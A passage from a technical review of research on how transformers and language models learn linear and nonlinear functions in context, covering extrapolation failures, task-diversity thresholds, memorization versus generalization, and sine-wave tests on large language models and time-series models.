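*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, by Liu, Grogan and colleagues, describes a 12-layer transformer trained on noise-free problems with five unknown weights and 20 examples. At test time they changed only the unknown weights, making them ten times larger. The singular values of the input table, which determine how fast gradient descent converges, stayed as they were in training. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸, while gradient descent kept about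 the same order of precision.

The outputs had grown, so some increase was inevitable. If a prediction ŵ·x scales exactly with the outputs, the squared error on a problem that is c times larger is

(cŵ·x − cw·x)² = c²(ŵ·x − w·x)².

When the outputs are multiplied by c = 10, the squared error should grow a hundredfold and the relative error should stay the same. The transformer's error grew a million times more than that. This is evidence against the transformer using exact least squares, ridge regression or any fixed number of gradient steps from zero, since the predictions of all these methods scale with the outputs.

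Predictions can still be useful after their error grows by a factor of 10⁸. The most precise transformers in the study had an error of about 10⁻⁸, which would grow to about 1, while always predicting zero on the larger problems would give an error of 100 or more. The 12-layer model probably started from a higher error, so its error may have ended up far above 1, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether the model lost precision or failed completely.

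*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) similarly found that when prompts were altered to force a chosen prediction, transformers and least squares disagreed more as that prediction moved further from the training distribution.

Liu and colleagues got much better results with BaseConv, an architecture that replaces attention with convolutions and direct multiplication. They trained a three-layer BaseConv model to compute one gradient from the examples and a current estimate of the weights. Then they ran it in a loop, using each gradient to improve the estimate. The final error was around 10⁻¹², and the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar outputs was 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's.

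The comparison is unequal because the BaseConv model learned only one step of a procedure the researchers had chosen, and a loop outside the model repeated it. When they trained BaseConv to predict the answer directly, it was no more precise than a transformer. A linear attention model trained on the same gradient steps was about as precise as BaseConv on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones it did nearly as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged. Linear attention can represent a gradient step exactly, but training it on those steps still didn't guarantee a procedure that works at every scale.

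### Boundary values

In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher describe the models' predictions when the outputs become too large. They trained more than 30 small transformers, with 1 to 18 layers, on functions of the form f(x) = ax + b. The models predicted well on new functions from the training distribution, but none of them could work out a and b for any line.

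The clearest example comes from a 12-layer model trained on functions f(x) = ax + b, with x, a and b between −5 and 5. The largest possible output in training was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given examples from f(x) = 9x, the model followed the line until the output reached about 30, at an x of about 3.3, which is well inside the trained range. For larger x, its predictions stayed at 30, although the correct output rises to 45 at x = 5. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher call such limits "boundary values". When the correct outputs were far beyond these limits, the predictions became erratic but stayed within them.

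They conjecture that a model memorizes the largest and smallest outputs from its training. This fits the limit of 30 but not their models trained on normally distributed data, which had limits of about ±13.7 with 12 layers and ±12 with 6. Among the 1.3 billion training points, several hundred outputs should have been larger than 13.7, with the largest near 20. A memorized maximum also wouldn't depend on the number of layers. The limits seem to fall where training data became too rare to shape the model's predictions.

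The errors began to grow well before the outputs reached the limits. The table gives average squared errors for models trained on standard normal weights and tested on weights with larger standard deviations, with the inputs unchanged.

| Standard deviation of the weights | 1-layer model | 12-layer model | Average of 3 nearest examples | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
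| 3 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 153.2 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.3 |

The predictions of the two simple rules in the last columns scale with the outputs, so their errors grow roughly a hundredfold from the first row to the last. The 12-layer model's error grows at least 1,400-fold. The model is much more accurate than the average of the three nearest examples on familiar weights but much less accurate on large ones, even though the averaging rule doesn't assume that the target is linear.

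Training on a wider range moves the limits outward but makes predictions for small values worse. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher describe this as a dilemma between generality and precision. In a follow-up by Naim, Bolte and Asher, a model trained with x, a and b between −1 and 1 had an error of 0.000009 on functions in that range, while one trained on the range from −10 to 10 had an error of 0.13 on the same functions.

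The second error is about 14,000 times larger, but the second model had also trained on much larger outputs, with an average square of about 1,140 compared with 0.44 for the first model. Relative to those values, the second error is 0.01% and the first is 0.002%, less than a sixfold difference. Most of the dilemma disappears if we assume that a transformer's precision is limited to a roughly fixed fraction of the outputs it trained on. A numerical approximation of least squares could have such a limit, although exact least squares does not.

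### Numerical limits as a defence

A model could follow a genuine procedure and still fail at large scales, because a transformer has to approximate some of the arithmetic and its approximations may only work on numbers of a certain size. Ordinary rounding can't explain such a failure, since computers store numbers to about the same relative precision at every size. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on the individual operations used in gradient descent. Two layers were enough to copy numbers between positions or apply a linear function with an error of 10⁻⁸, but even eight layers only reached an error of 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. Liu and colleagues also proved that one softmax attention head can't square a number exactly.

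Gradient descent multiplies inputs by outputs at every step. If a transformer learned an approximate multiplication that is accurate only for familiar numbers, larger outputs would cause errors at every step, even if the algorithm were otherwise correct. Liu and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, partly because transformers with 64 layers were hardly more precise than those with 32, whereas gradient descent kept improving until it reached the limit of the number format's precision.

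#### Normalization

Normalization layers explain the boundary values more directly. Before making its prediction, a standard transformer takes the vector z at the query and replaces it with

(z − mean)/√(variance + ε),

where the mean and variance are taken over the vector's entries and ε is a small constant. The result can't be longer than √d, where d is the number of entries. With 256 entries, the maximum length is 16, however large z was. The model then multiplies the entries by fixed parameters and adds them up, so its prediction has a fixed maximum. Naim, Bolte and Asher prove that such a model can't follow any line indefinitely, even if its earlier layers have computed the right answer. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) gives a related result for very wide networks trained to convergence, whose predictions stay bounded at any distance from the training data.

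This would be a good defence if removing the final normalization fixed the problem. Naim, Bolte and Asher retrained a model without it and compared the errors on lines. They also built a hybrid in which a transformer computes features from the inputs and an exact ridge regression formula fits the outputs. They trained on coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested on ranges 3 and 10 times as wide.

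| Model | Trained range | 3 times wider | 10 times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.1 |
| Retrained without final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 36.0 |
| Hybrid with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

Removing the limit on the predictions made almost no difference, so the standard model wasn't computing the right answer and then cutting it off. The hybrid was less precise on familiar functions. But at ten times the range, its error rose only about 110-fold, close to the hundredfold increase expected of a real linear procedure, because the researchers had built such a procedure into it.

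Normalization can even be part of a correct procedure. The model in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* uses it to perform the division in the least-squares formula, though the paper leaves queries outside the training distribution for future work.

Larger numbers can also change how a model distributes its attention. As Naim, Bolte and Asher moved the query further from the training range, the first layer put more of its attention weight on a few positions. At nine times the trained range, the weights were as concentrated as if the model were using only 1.8 positions, so most of the examples had little influence on that layer. Flattening the weights did not restore accuracy, even when they retrained the model with flattened weights.

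#### A fixed number of layers

If each layer performs one step of gradient descent, a transformer takes a fixed number of steps. The number it needs depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the inputs' average square in their most spread-out direction to that in their least spread-out direction. According to *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024), the number of layers a linear attention model needs grows at least as fast as log κ. In the tests by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, κ rose from 1 to 41 and 161. A model with enough layers for its training inputs could easily have too few for the shifted ones, so their result is weak evidence against a gradient-based procedure.

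One proposed remedy is a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* proves that looped transformers are robust to changes in distribution under mild assumptions, while ordinary ones with many layers can fail after very small changes. In experiments, however, *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a looped model matched a standard one on familiar problems, but that its preference for simple solutions could hurt it when the inputs were rescaled.

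Having too few layers can't explain the failures on larger weights. After any fixed number of gradient steps from zero, the estimated weights are still proportional to the outputs, so stopping early leaves the same relative error at every scale. A model running gradient descent could fail this way only because of approximate arithmetic, normalization or something similar.

Naim, Bolte and Asher also trained a model on lines with inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, so that none of the numbers grew in magnitude. The predictions deteriorated sharply as soon as the inputs became negative. A procedure that works only this close to its training data is hard to distinguish from a narrow heuristic, even if the model did learn to multiply positive inputs.

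## How variety in training changes what is learned

Garg and colleagues trained their model on a new linear function in every prompt, so it gained little from memorizing any of them. When there are only a few training functions, memorizing them becomes a good strategy, and a transformer of the same design can learn a rule specialized to those functions instead of a general one.

### Remembering a list or fitting a line

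In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on noisy linear functions of eight inputs, with up to 16 examples per prompt. They fixed a list of M weight vectors before training and drew the function for every training prompt from that list. They compared the trained models with two predictors.

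The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible error on the training functions. It averages the listed vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of wᵢ on the context examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ², which ignores the list and suits any weights from the normal distribution that supplied it.

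Suppose the list holds only the slopes 1 and 2, the noise variance is 0.25, and the examples are (1, 1.4) and (2, 2.8), which lie on a line with slope 1.4. The total squared errors of the two listed slopes are 0.8 and 1.8, so the memorizing predictor weights them 88% and 12% and estimates a slope of 1.12. Ridge regression estimates 1.33. With more examples, ridge regression approaches 1.4, while the memorizing predictor settles on 1.

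With up to about 64 listed vectors, the transformers closely matched the memorizing predictor, doing very well on listed functions and poorly on new ones. With longer lists they moved toward ridge regression, even though this gave them a higher training error than the memorizing predictor. Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, because more training on the same list made a model more like the memorizing predictor below that point and more like ridge regression above it. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors, which stayed the same when they trained it four times longer.

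Even a list of 32,768 vectors is too short for memorization to work on new functions. By a rough calculation, using the listed vector closest to a new one would leave about 12% of the error from always predicting zero, however long the prompt. On new functions, the transformers did much better than the memorizing predictor. They also beat a version that replaced each listed vector with a small spread of nearby vectors, so imprecise memory doesn't explain their success.

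The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of input dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate. Adding layers or width to the smaller transformer raised the threshold, presumably because a larger model can store a longer list.

A single layer of linear attention needs far fewer training functions to generalize. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), it starts to generalize when the number of training functions exceeds the number of input dimensions, whatever functions appear in the test. With eight input dimensions, that would be about eight functions. Such a layer can't compute the exponential weights that the memorizing predictor needs, so its design prevents much of the specialization that a full transformer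 can learn.

### Training on part of a sphere

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training functions, but the functions' weight vectors could point in any direction. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, by Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), also varied the range of directions. All the training weight vectors had length 1, so each linear function of ten inputs was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Training used only the points within an angle φ of a fixed pole, a region called a spherical cap. The cap covers half the sphere at φ = 90° and all of it at φ = 180°.

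They trained 12 models, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and gave each prompt 50 examples. They then tested every model on narrow bands of the sphere, from the center of the cap to the opposite pole. Without noise, models trained on caps narrower than about 120° predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it. Once φ reached about 120°, the error was low and nearly the same over the whole sphere. With a noise variance of 0.25, this happened at about 135°. Even below these thresholds, models trained on caps of at least 45° had some success outside them.

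Functions near the opposite pole are training functions with their signs reversed. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero would each do equally well at both poles, because reversing the signs of the outputs reverses the signs of their predictions. A model that succeeds at one pole and fails at the other has learned a rule that depends on where its training functions were.

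This specialization helped when there were few examples. Models trained on narrow caps beat least squares inside those caps because they needed less evidence to locate the function. Models trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, although their error didn't fall to exactly zero after ten examples. Models with φ of at least 45° also handled weight vectors shorter than those in training, which is an easier change than the larger weights that caused most of the failures in the previous section.

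#### The 480-model experiment

Goddard and colleagues then varied the cap and the number of functions together. They combined 12 angles with 10 list lengths, from 4 to 2,048 functions, and trained four models for each combination, or 480 in total. A model counted as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error. At the opposite pole, this cutoff equals 4% of the error from always predicting zero. The results formed three regions:

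- With few functions, models failed on new functions even inside the cap.
- With many functions from a narrow cap, they succeeded on new functions inside it but failed at the opposite pole.
- With many functions from a wide cap, they succeeded in both places.

The boundary for success at the opposite pole ran diagonally across the chart, so success depended on both the cap's angle and the number of training functions. Models trained on a few functions from a wide cap did badly even on new functions inside the cap, perhaps because the training functions were too far apart. Some models succeeded with 2,048 functions or fewer. This doesn't contradict the much higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, because they asked a different question, which was whether further training would move a model toward ridge regression.

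The critical angle stayed near 120° for models with two, three and ten layers. It also barely changed with the number of input dimensions, even with as few as three. A small shift would be easy to miss with angles 15° apart, as in the main experiment.

#### Nonlinear functions and varied inputs

A similar change occurred with small ReLU networks of three inputs and 12 parameters. When Goddard and colleagues drew all 12 parameters from one sphere, models generalized from about 60°. When they drew the two layers' parameters from separate spheres, models generalized from about 135°. The angle is lower for the single sphere partly because all the output weights are zero at its pole, so nearby networks produce outputs close to zero and are easy to predict.

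Models that had to predict which side of a boundary an input fell on began to generalize at about 135°. In another test, where the weights covered the whole sphere and the inputs came from a cap, the change was noisier and occurred at about 105°. Goddard and colleagues suggest that too little variety in the inputs may explain why Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers failed when the inputs shifted.

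### Why the optimal predictor fails outside the cap

A predictor is Bayes-optimal for a training distribution if no other predictor has a lower average error on it. For functions from a cap, it averages all the weight vectors in the cap in proportion to how plausible they are after the examples:

ŵ = ∫ w·p(w)·L(w) dw / ∫ p(w)·L(w) dw.

Here p(w) is the training distribution and L(w) is the probability of the observed outputs if w is the true vector. Because p(w) is zero outside the cap, no examples can make a vector there plausible. The estimate is therefore an average of vectors in the cap. Those vectors have length 1 and their average is usually shorter, so the estimate usually isn't exactly in the cap, although Goddard and colleagues say it always is. With many examples, it does settle on the vector in the cap closest to the true one.

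For the function at the opposite pole, the closest vector in the cap is 180° − φ away. Two unit vectors separated by an angle a have a squared distance of 2 − 2cos a, so with standard normal inputs the optimal predictor's error is 2 + 2cos φ. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

From the training distribution alone, without examples, the best estimate is the average training vector. The table's third column gives the share of the error that this estimate removes for functions inside the cap. All values are for ten dimensions.

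| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere inside it | Error removed before any examples | Optimal predictor's error at the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 58% | 3.41 |
| 90° | 50% | 6.7% | 2.00 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.14% | 1.00 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.003% | 0.59 |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0 |

At 120°, the optimal predictor for the training data does no better at the opposite pole than always predicting zero. The transformer was accurate there, so it must have learned something else. Any predictor that generalizes to the rest of the sphere must be less than optimal on the training data, but by 120° its error on that data need only be slightly higher, because knowing the cap hardly helps. At 45° the error would be much higher than optimal, at least on short prompts.

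A 120° cap already covers 94% of a ten-dimensional sphere, as the table shows, which makes the result seem less surprising. But coverage can't fully explain it, because the critical angle was still near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75% of the sphere and knowing the cap removes about 6% of the error.

### Directions and function classes missing from training

Even a narrow cap contains some variation in all ten directions. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied training that leaves directions out. They drew each weight vector from one of two perpendicular subspaces, so mixtures of the two had zero probability in training. They proved that a single linear attention layer with very long prompts still learns functions whose weights mix the two subspaces.

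The model's error is predictable when the test weights lie outside the combined subspace. If the weights tilt out of it by an angle θ, the error beyond the noise is sin²θ times the error of always predicting zero, which is 25% of that error at 30° and 100% at 90°. Kwon and colleagues' GPT-2 models showed the same pattern, and the failures Hill and colleagues reported on orthogonal weights correspond to the 90° case.

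Kwon and colleagues conclude that a model generalizes only if the test weights lie in the span of the training weights, which is the set of all their linear combinations. This isn't sufficient for a full transformer. A 15° cap spans all ten dimensions, but the model trained on it still failed on most of the sphere. Under the same theory, a single linear attention layer trained on that cap with very long prompts would succeed on the whole sphere, so the theory doesn't explain the 120° threshold.

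In all of these experiments, the test functions belonged to the trained class. Every point on Goddard and colleagues' sphere is a linear function, so a model that generalizes to the whole sphere has at best learned to fit linear functions correctly. Given a sine wave, it can only fit a line. Training on a wider variety of linear functions therefore isn't enough for a model to predict sine waves, just as more linear functions didn't help Wang and colleagues' models with quadratic functions or ReLU networks.

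The ReLU experiment has the same limit, since it used networks of one form for both training and testing. So does *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), which found that more varied training narrowed the gap between seen and unseen tasks for nonlinear functions that depend on a single direction in the input.

### Competing solutions during training

The length of training also affects which rule a model uses. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) followed two-layer transformers as they trained on lists of 1 to 32,768 weight vectors. With the shortest lists, the models learned the memorizing predictor directly. With 16 to 128 vectors, their error on new functions first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialized. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and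 stayed close to it until training ended.

Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In the Bayesian theory they borrow, a solution's score after n training samples is approximately

n·(average loss) + (complexity)·log n,

and the solution with the lower score wins. Ridge regression has a slightly higher loss on the listed functions but, except with very short lists, lower complexity. Suppose the complexity gap is 20. If the loss gap is 0.01, ridge regression wins until about 20,000 samples, and if the loss gap is 0.001, it wins until about 250,000. Longer lists shrink the loss gap, because ridge regression becomes nearly optimal for them, and so they delay the switch.

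The measured losses and complexities mostly followed this pattern. But the theory describes Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent, and it predicts that ridge regression should always be replaced eventually. This did not appear to happen in the models with long lists, and Carroll and colleagues do not determine why.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a similar trade-off to make numerical predictions. They treated a transformer's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and calculated the weights from the length of training and the number of tasks. With three fitted constants per setting, this formula explained about 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. It also worked well for a classification task and for predicting draws from urns of colored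 balls. The fits used sequences from the training tasks, so they don't test the formula on unfamiliar tasks.

Their formula implies that the time a model takes to switch to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks. They also dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the generalizing predictor. In their own urn experiments, models trained on many tasks still drifted slowly toward memorizing. If regression models do the same, the threshold partly reflects how long researchers train them.

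#### More than two possible rules

Some of the clearest evidence of competition comes from Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from 4 to 2,048 such chains. They identified four rules a model can follow. It can recognize a training chain or estimate a new one from the prompt, and it can do either by counting single states or pairs of neighboring states.

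With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 training steps and later rose. Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four rules to the model's predictions on training chains alone, and the resulting weights predicted this fall and rise on new chains. A model four times wider needed 16 times as many chains before the general pair-counting rule appeared. Making a model larger without adding variety can therefore make it more specialized.

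In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two thresholds in a similar setup. At about 94 chains, the outcome depended on a race between the parts of the network that implement the two kinds of rule. Across 64 runs that differed only in random seed, some models learned the general rule early and others never did. Slowing the learning of the general rule roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain raised it tenfold.

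The other threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to depend on how many chains the network can store. Between the two thresholds, models learned the general rule first and later replaced it with memorization. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the general rule to last indefinitely, but they estimated the threshold by extrapolating from how long the replacement took with fewer chains.

#### Why the general rule comes first

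Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, predicted the order in which the general and specialized solutions appear from the amount of data each requires. Their documents come from D topics, each with its own probabilities for K words. A specialized model has to learn roughly D × K numbers, while the general rule, which estimates the probabilities from word counts in the prompt, requires roughly K², however many topics there are. With 32 words and 512 topics, specialization requires 16,384 numbers and the general rule requires 1,024. The general rule can therefore appear early, and specialization follows once the number of training words exceeds D × K. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely.

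On this account, the general rule fades as the training data grows unless something limits the model or its training. The storage limit that Gibson and colleagues propose would be one such constraint, so the two results are compatible. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a related result, that further training worsens predictions on new tasks when there are few training tasks but steadily improves them when there are many.

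The two kinds of rule can also help each other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a task that models could solve from either the prompt or their parameters. The models eventually combined the two strategies, and cooperation between strategies may explain why pure in-context learning appeared at all before it faded. A test on unfamiliar functions can therefore give different results at different points in one training run, even when the error on familiar functions has barely changed.

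## Language models given numbers in the prompt

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose every function that a model trained on, so they knew which test functions were new. A language model such as GPT-4 or Llama trains on an enormous amount of text, and outsiders rarely know everything in it. That text almost certainly includes tables of sines, worked regression exercises and programs that fit curves. We therefore can't assume that a sine wave is unfamiliar to a language model, even when the model fails on it, and a success may come from recognizing a common curve.

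### Numbers as tokens

Unlike the small transformers, which received numbers directly, a language model receives tokens, the pieces of text that it treats as units, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* that GPT-4 and the Llama 3 models represent any three-digit number as one token, while Gemma 4 splits it into single digits. For their tests, they rescaled each sequence to whole numbers between 50 and 950 and separated the numbers with commas. A sine wave between −1 and 1 loses almost no precision, since one step on the new scale is 0.0022 on the original.

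The training objective makes a bigger difference. The regression transformers minimized squared error, so when two answers are equally plausible, their best prediction is the average. Suppose a model gives a line and a sine equal probability after the five sine points from the first section. At the input 3, the line gives 1.29 and the sine gives 0.14, so the best prediction is about 0.71. A language model that outputs its most probable answer would give one of the two. An answer of 1.29 therefore doesn't show that the model gave probability only to lines, and an experimenter would have to sample many answers to find out.

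Language models may also start with some of the features needed to fit a wave. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that their internal vectors for numbers have a sinusoidal structure, with the same frequencies in every model surveyed. A linear fit on sines and cosines can reproduce any wave that matches one of their frequencies. Models may use these vectors as features for regression, though this is only a guess. If they do, some waves will be much easier to fit than others, and which ones will depend on how the experimenter scales the inputs.

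### The TinyLlama sine test

In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng describe a sine test for TinyLlama-1.1B, but they give no results for the model on either lines or sines. The test begins with linear problems, y = Wx, with inputs drawn evenly between −α and α. They compare the model's squared error with that of one gradient step from zero and that of GD++, a variant that first transforms the inputs so that gradient descent works better. They then test the model on sine waves to look for "benign overfitting" or "algorithmic breakdown".

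The design could have produced useful evidence if TinyLlama's predictions had followed one of the baselines on lines and continued to follow it on sines. The linear result has to come first, because an algorithm can't break down in a model that never ran it. (Benign overfitting doesn't really apply here. It means fitting wrong labels without losing accuracy on new inputs, and a clean sine wave has no wrong labels.) Interpreting the sine result would also require three controls:

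- The best linear fit. A model that simply fitted a line could seem far better than a gradient step with an unsuitable step size.
- The nearest neighbor. A model that copies the output of the closest example can beat the best line without knowing anything about sines.
- A matched input range. Linear functions on the same inputs, written with the same number of digits, would show whether the model has trouble with the sine or with the numbers themselves.

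Chandrupatla and colleagues report language-model results only for GPT-4o-mini and a small Gemini 2.0 model, which had to sort points into two classes centered on μ and −μ. Accuracy on new points was often moderate to high. When μ had length 6.45, a linear rule that averages the examples, after flipping the sign of one class, would be right more than 99.9% of the time, even with 200 dimensions and five examples, so any accuracy clearly below that is worse than a basic linear learner's. When μ had length 0.3, even a learner that knew μ exactly would be right only 62% of the time, so we can learn very little from accuracy near chance.

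### Comparisons with standard regression methods

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) made an early broad comparison in *From Words to Numbers*. They gave 12 language models 50 examples per prompt, with the numbers written as text to two decimals, and told the models to output only their estimate. They repeated each test with 100 random datasets.

On linear functions of three inputs, only one of which affected the output, Claude 3 Opus had an average absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for least squares, 2.26 for GPT-4, and 5.32 for random forests, which average many decision trees. The data contained no noise, so least squares would have been exact if the numbers hadn't been rounded. For weights between 0 and 100, rounding the inputs to two decimals causes an average error of about 0.125, so Claude 3 Opus was close to the best possible result. GPT-4's error was about 18 times what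 rounding can explain, so it wasn't computing least squares accurately. Claude 3 Opus also did worse relative to other methods when more of the inputs mattered, although the number of relevant inputs makes no difference to least squares with 50 examples.

The test closest to a sine wave used the function

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100),

with x between 0 and 100. Claude 3 Opus did best, and eight of the ten best methods were language models. This is impressive, but the examples covered the curve densely. The waves are 33 and 40 units long, and the average gap between examples is only 2. By a rough calculation, joining neighboring examples with straight lines gives an average error of about 0.5, copying the nearest example gives about 1.6, and the best straight line through all the data gives about 8. A model could therefore do very well here by interpolating, without working out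 that the curve contains waves.

Vacareanu and colleagues also compared the language models with 70 versions of nearest-neighbor regression. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every dataset, so they were not just copying or averaging nearby outputs. They could still have been interpolating, though. One of the 70 versions averages the two nearest examples, with more weight on the closer one. This equals straight-line interpolation when the examples lie on opposite sides of the query, but about half the time both lie on the same side.

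They invented five new formulas to reduce the risk of familiar test data. But a new formula can still describe a familiar kind of function, and lines and waves are both common in text. They also told models the names of three well-known benchmark functions, which made no significant difference. This is evidence that the models weren't recalling those benchmarks by name, but it can't show that sums of sines were unfamiliar. The language models did noticeably worse when a randomly initialized neural network produced the outputs. The models may rely on the kinds of function that people write down, or the random networks may be harder to interpolate.

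#### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. If an experimenter draws the test functions from a known Gaussian process, the lowest achievable error is known. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters this way, using functions drawn from smooth and jagged kernels and giving the models up to 49 examples. The models' errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression as the prompts got longer, and stayed well below the expected error of copying the nearest example.

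The nearest-neighbor baseline is very weak if the settings in the paper are right. The functions and the noise both have a variance of 0.001, so copying the nearest output copies as much noise as signal. Even with unlimited examples, the baseline's average absolute error would be about 0.036, the same as always predicting zero, while predicting with the true function would give about 0.025. A model could therefore match or beat the baseline while ignoring its examples, so only the comparison with Gaussian-process regression shows real learning.

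Akata and colleagues also calculated which kernel made the models' predictions most likely. For functions of one input, it was the most jagged kernel, even when the true functions were smooth. But a jagged kernel allows for large deviations, so it gives a reasonable probability to almost any prediction. When they ran the same analysis on a Gaussian process with the smooth kernel, its predictions also seemed more likely under the jagged one. This makes the models' apparent preference for jagged functions doubtful, although some preference for functions that vary over short distances remained after a correction.

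Fine-tuning on smooth functions lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's error on new smooth functions. When the fine-tuning used ordinary supervised training, it also tended to make the model's predictions on jagged functions less likely. Extra training on one kind of function can make a model more specialized, as with the small transformers.

The queries in this study came from the same interval as the examples, as they did in the line-plus-waves test. A local average can follow a sine wave inside that interval but cannot continue it outside. To show that a model has identified a sine wave, an experimenter should place some queries well beyond the last example.

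#### Words and order

The prompt can also describe the function class in words. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave several models a few points from functions of known families, including sine waves, and asked for predictions without written reasoning. For the same points, naming the correct family improved the predictions and naming a wrong one made them worse. Describing the function only as nonlinear had little effect on accuracy.

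The results also depended on the format of the prompt. When a model answered many queries in one list, its later answers followed its earlier ones and matched the original points less closely than when it answered each query separately. Changing the order of the examples also changed the answers. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent on the full set of examples all add up one contribution per example, so the order can't affect their predictions. A model whose answers change with the order isn't following any of these methods exactly.

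### Sine waves as sequences

Many tests with language models present a sine as an evenly spaced sequence of values instead of input-output pairs. This makes it a linear problem, because

sin(ω(t + 1) + ρ) = 2 cos ω · sin(ωt + ρ) − sin(ω(t − 1) + ρ).

In a sine sequence with evenly spaced inputs, each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one, minus the one before that. The inputs of the five sine points from the first section are 0.5 apart, so the multiple is 2 cos 0.5 = 1.755, and the next value is 1.755 × 0.598 − 0.909 = 0.14, which is correct. Least squares can find both weights from the five points. A linear learner can therefore continue a sine sequence if it relates each output to the two before it, which gives 0.14 here. If it relates each output to its input, it predicts 1.29.

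Copying also works if the wave repeats after a whole number of steps. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences from the logistic map, a simple formula that produces repeating or chaotic sequences depending on one parameter. They mainly studied the model's attention and internal vectors, not the accuracy of its forecasts. For a sequence that repeated every 64 numbers, attention over roughly the first 128 tokens formed a tight cluster like those in chaotic sequences, but no similar clusters formed later. Those 128 tokens hold 64 numbers and 64 commas, which is one full cycle. We would expect this if the model copies, because it has nothing to copy until the sequence starts to repeat. A sine test can make copying harder by using a wave that doesn't repeat after a whole number of steps, such as sin 1, sin 2, sin 3 and so on, though that sequence still nearly repeats every 44 steps.

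Some results suggest that language models do more than copy from the prompt. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gave models numerical solutions of partial differential equations, which describe processes such as the spread of heat, but not the equations. With at least ten earlier time steps in the prompt, the models' errors fell at about the same rate as those of simple classical solvers, which use the equations. But a finer spatial grid made the models less accurate, because they had to write longer outputs.

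#### Models trained on time series

Time-series foundation models train on large collections of numerical sequences and then forecast new ones with their weights fixed. Their training data includes periodic patterns like sine waves. *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how the developers of Chronos, one such model, created extra training series by randomly combining linear, periodic and smooth patterns. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that the training data of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 was heavily skewed toward cyclical series, which could explain some of the models' failures on other patterns.

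*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai on 28 kinds of simple series, including sines, straight lines and exponential growth. On trends and periodic series, all three models tended to predict values too close to the historical average. One measure compares how much the true series and the forecast move. A score of 1 is ideal, and higher scores mean the forecast is too flat. The models' averages ranged from 1.88 to 2.20. These averages combine sines with trends, so they don't show how badly the models did on sines alone.

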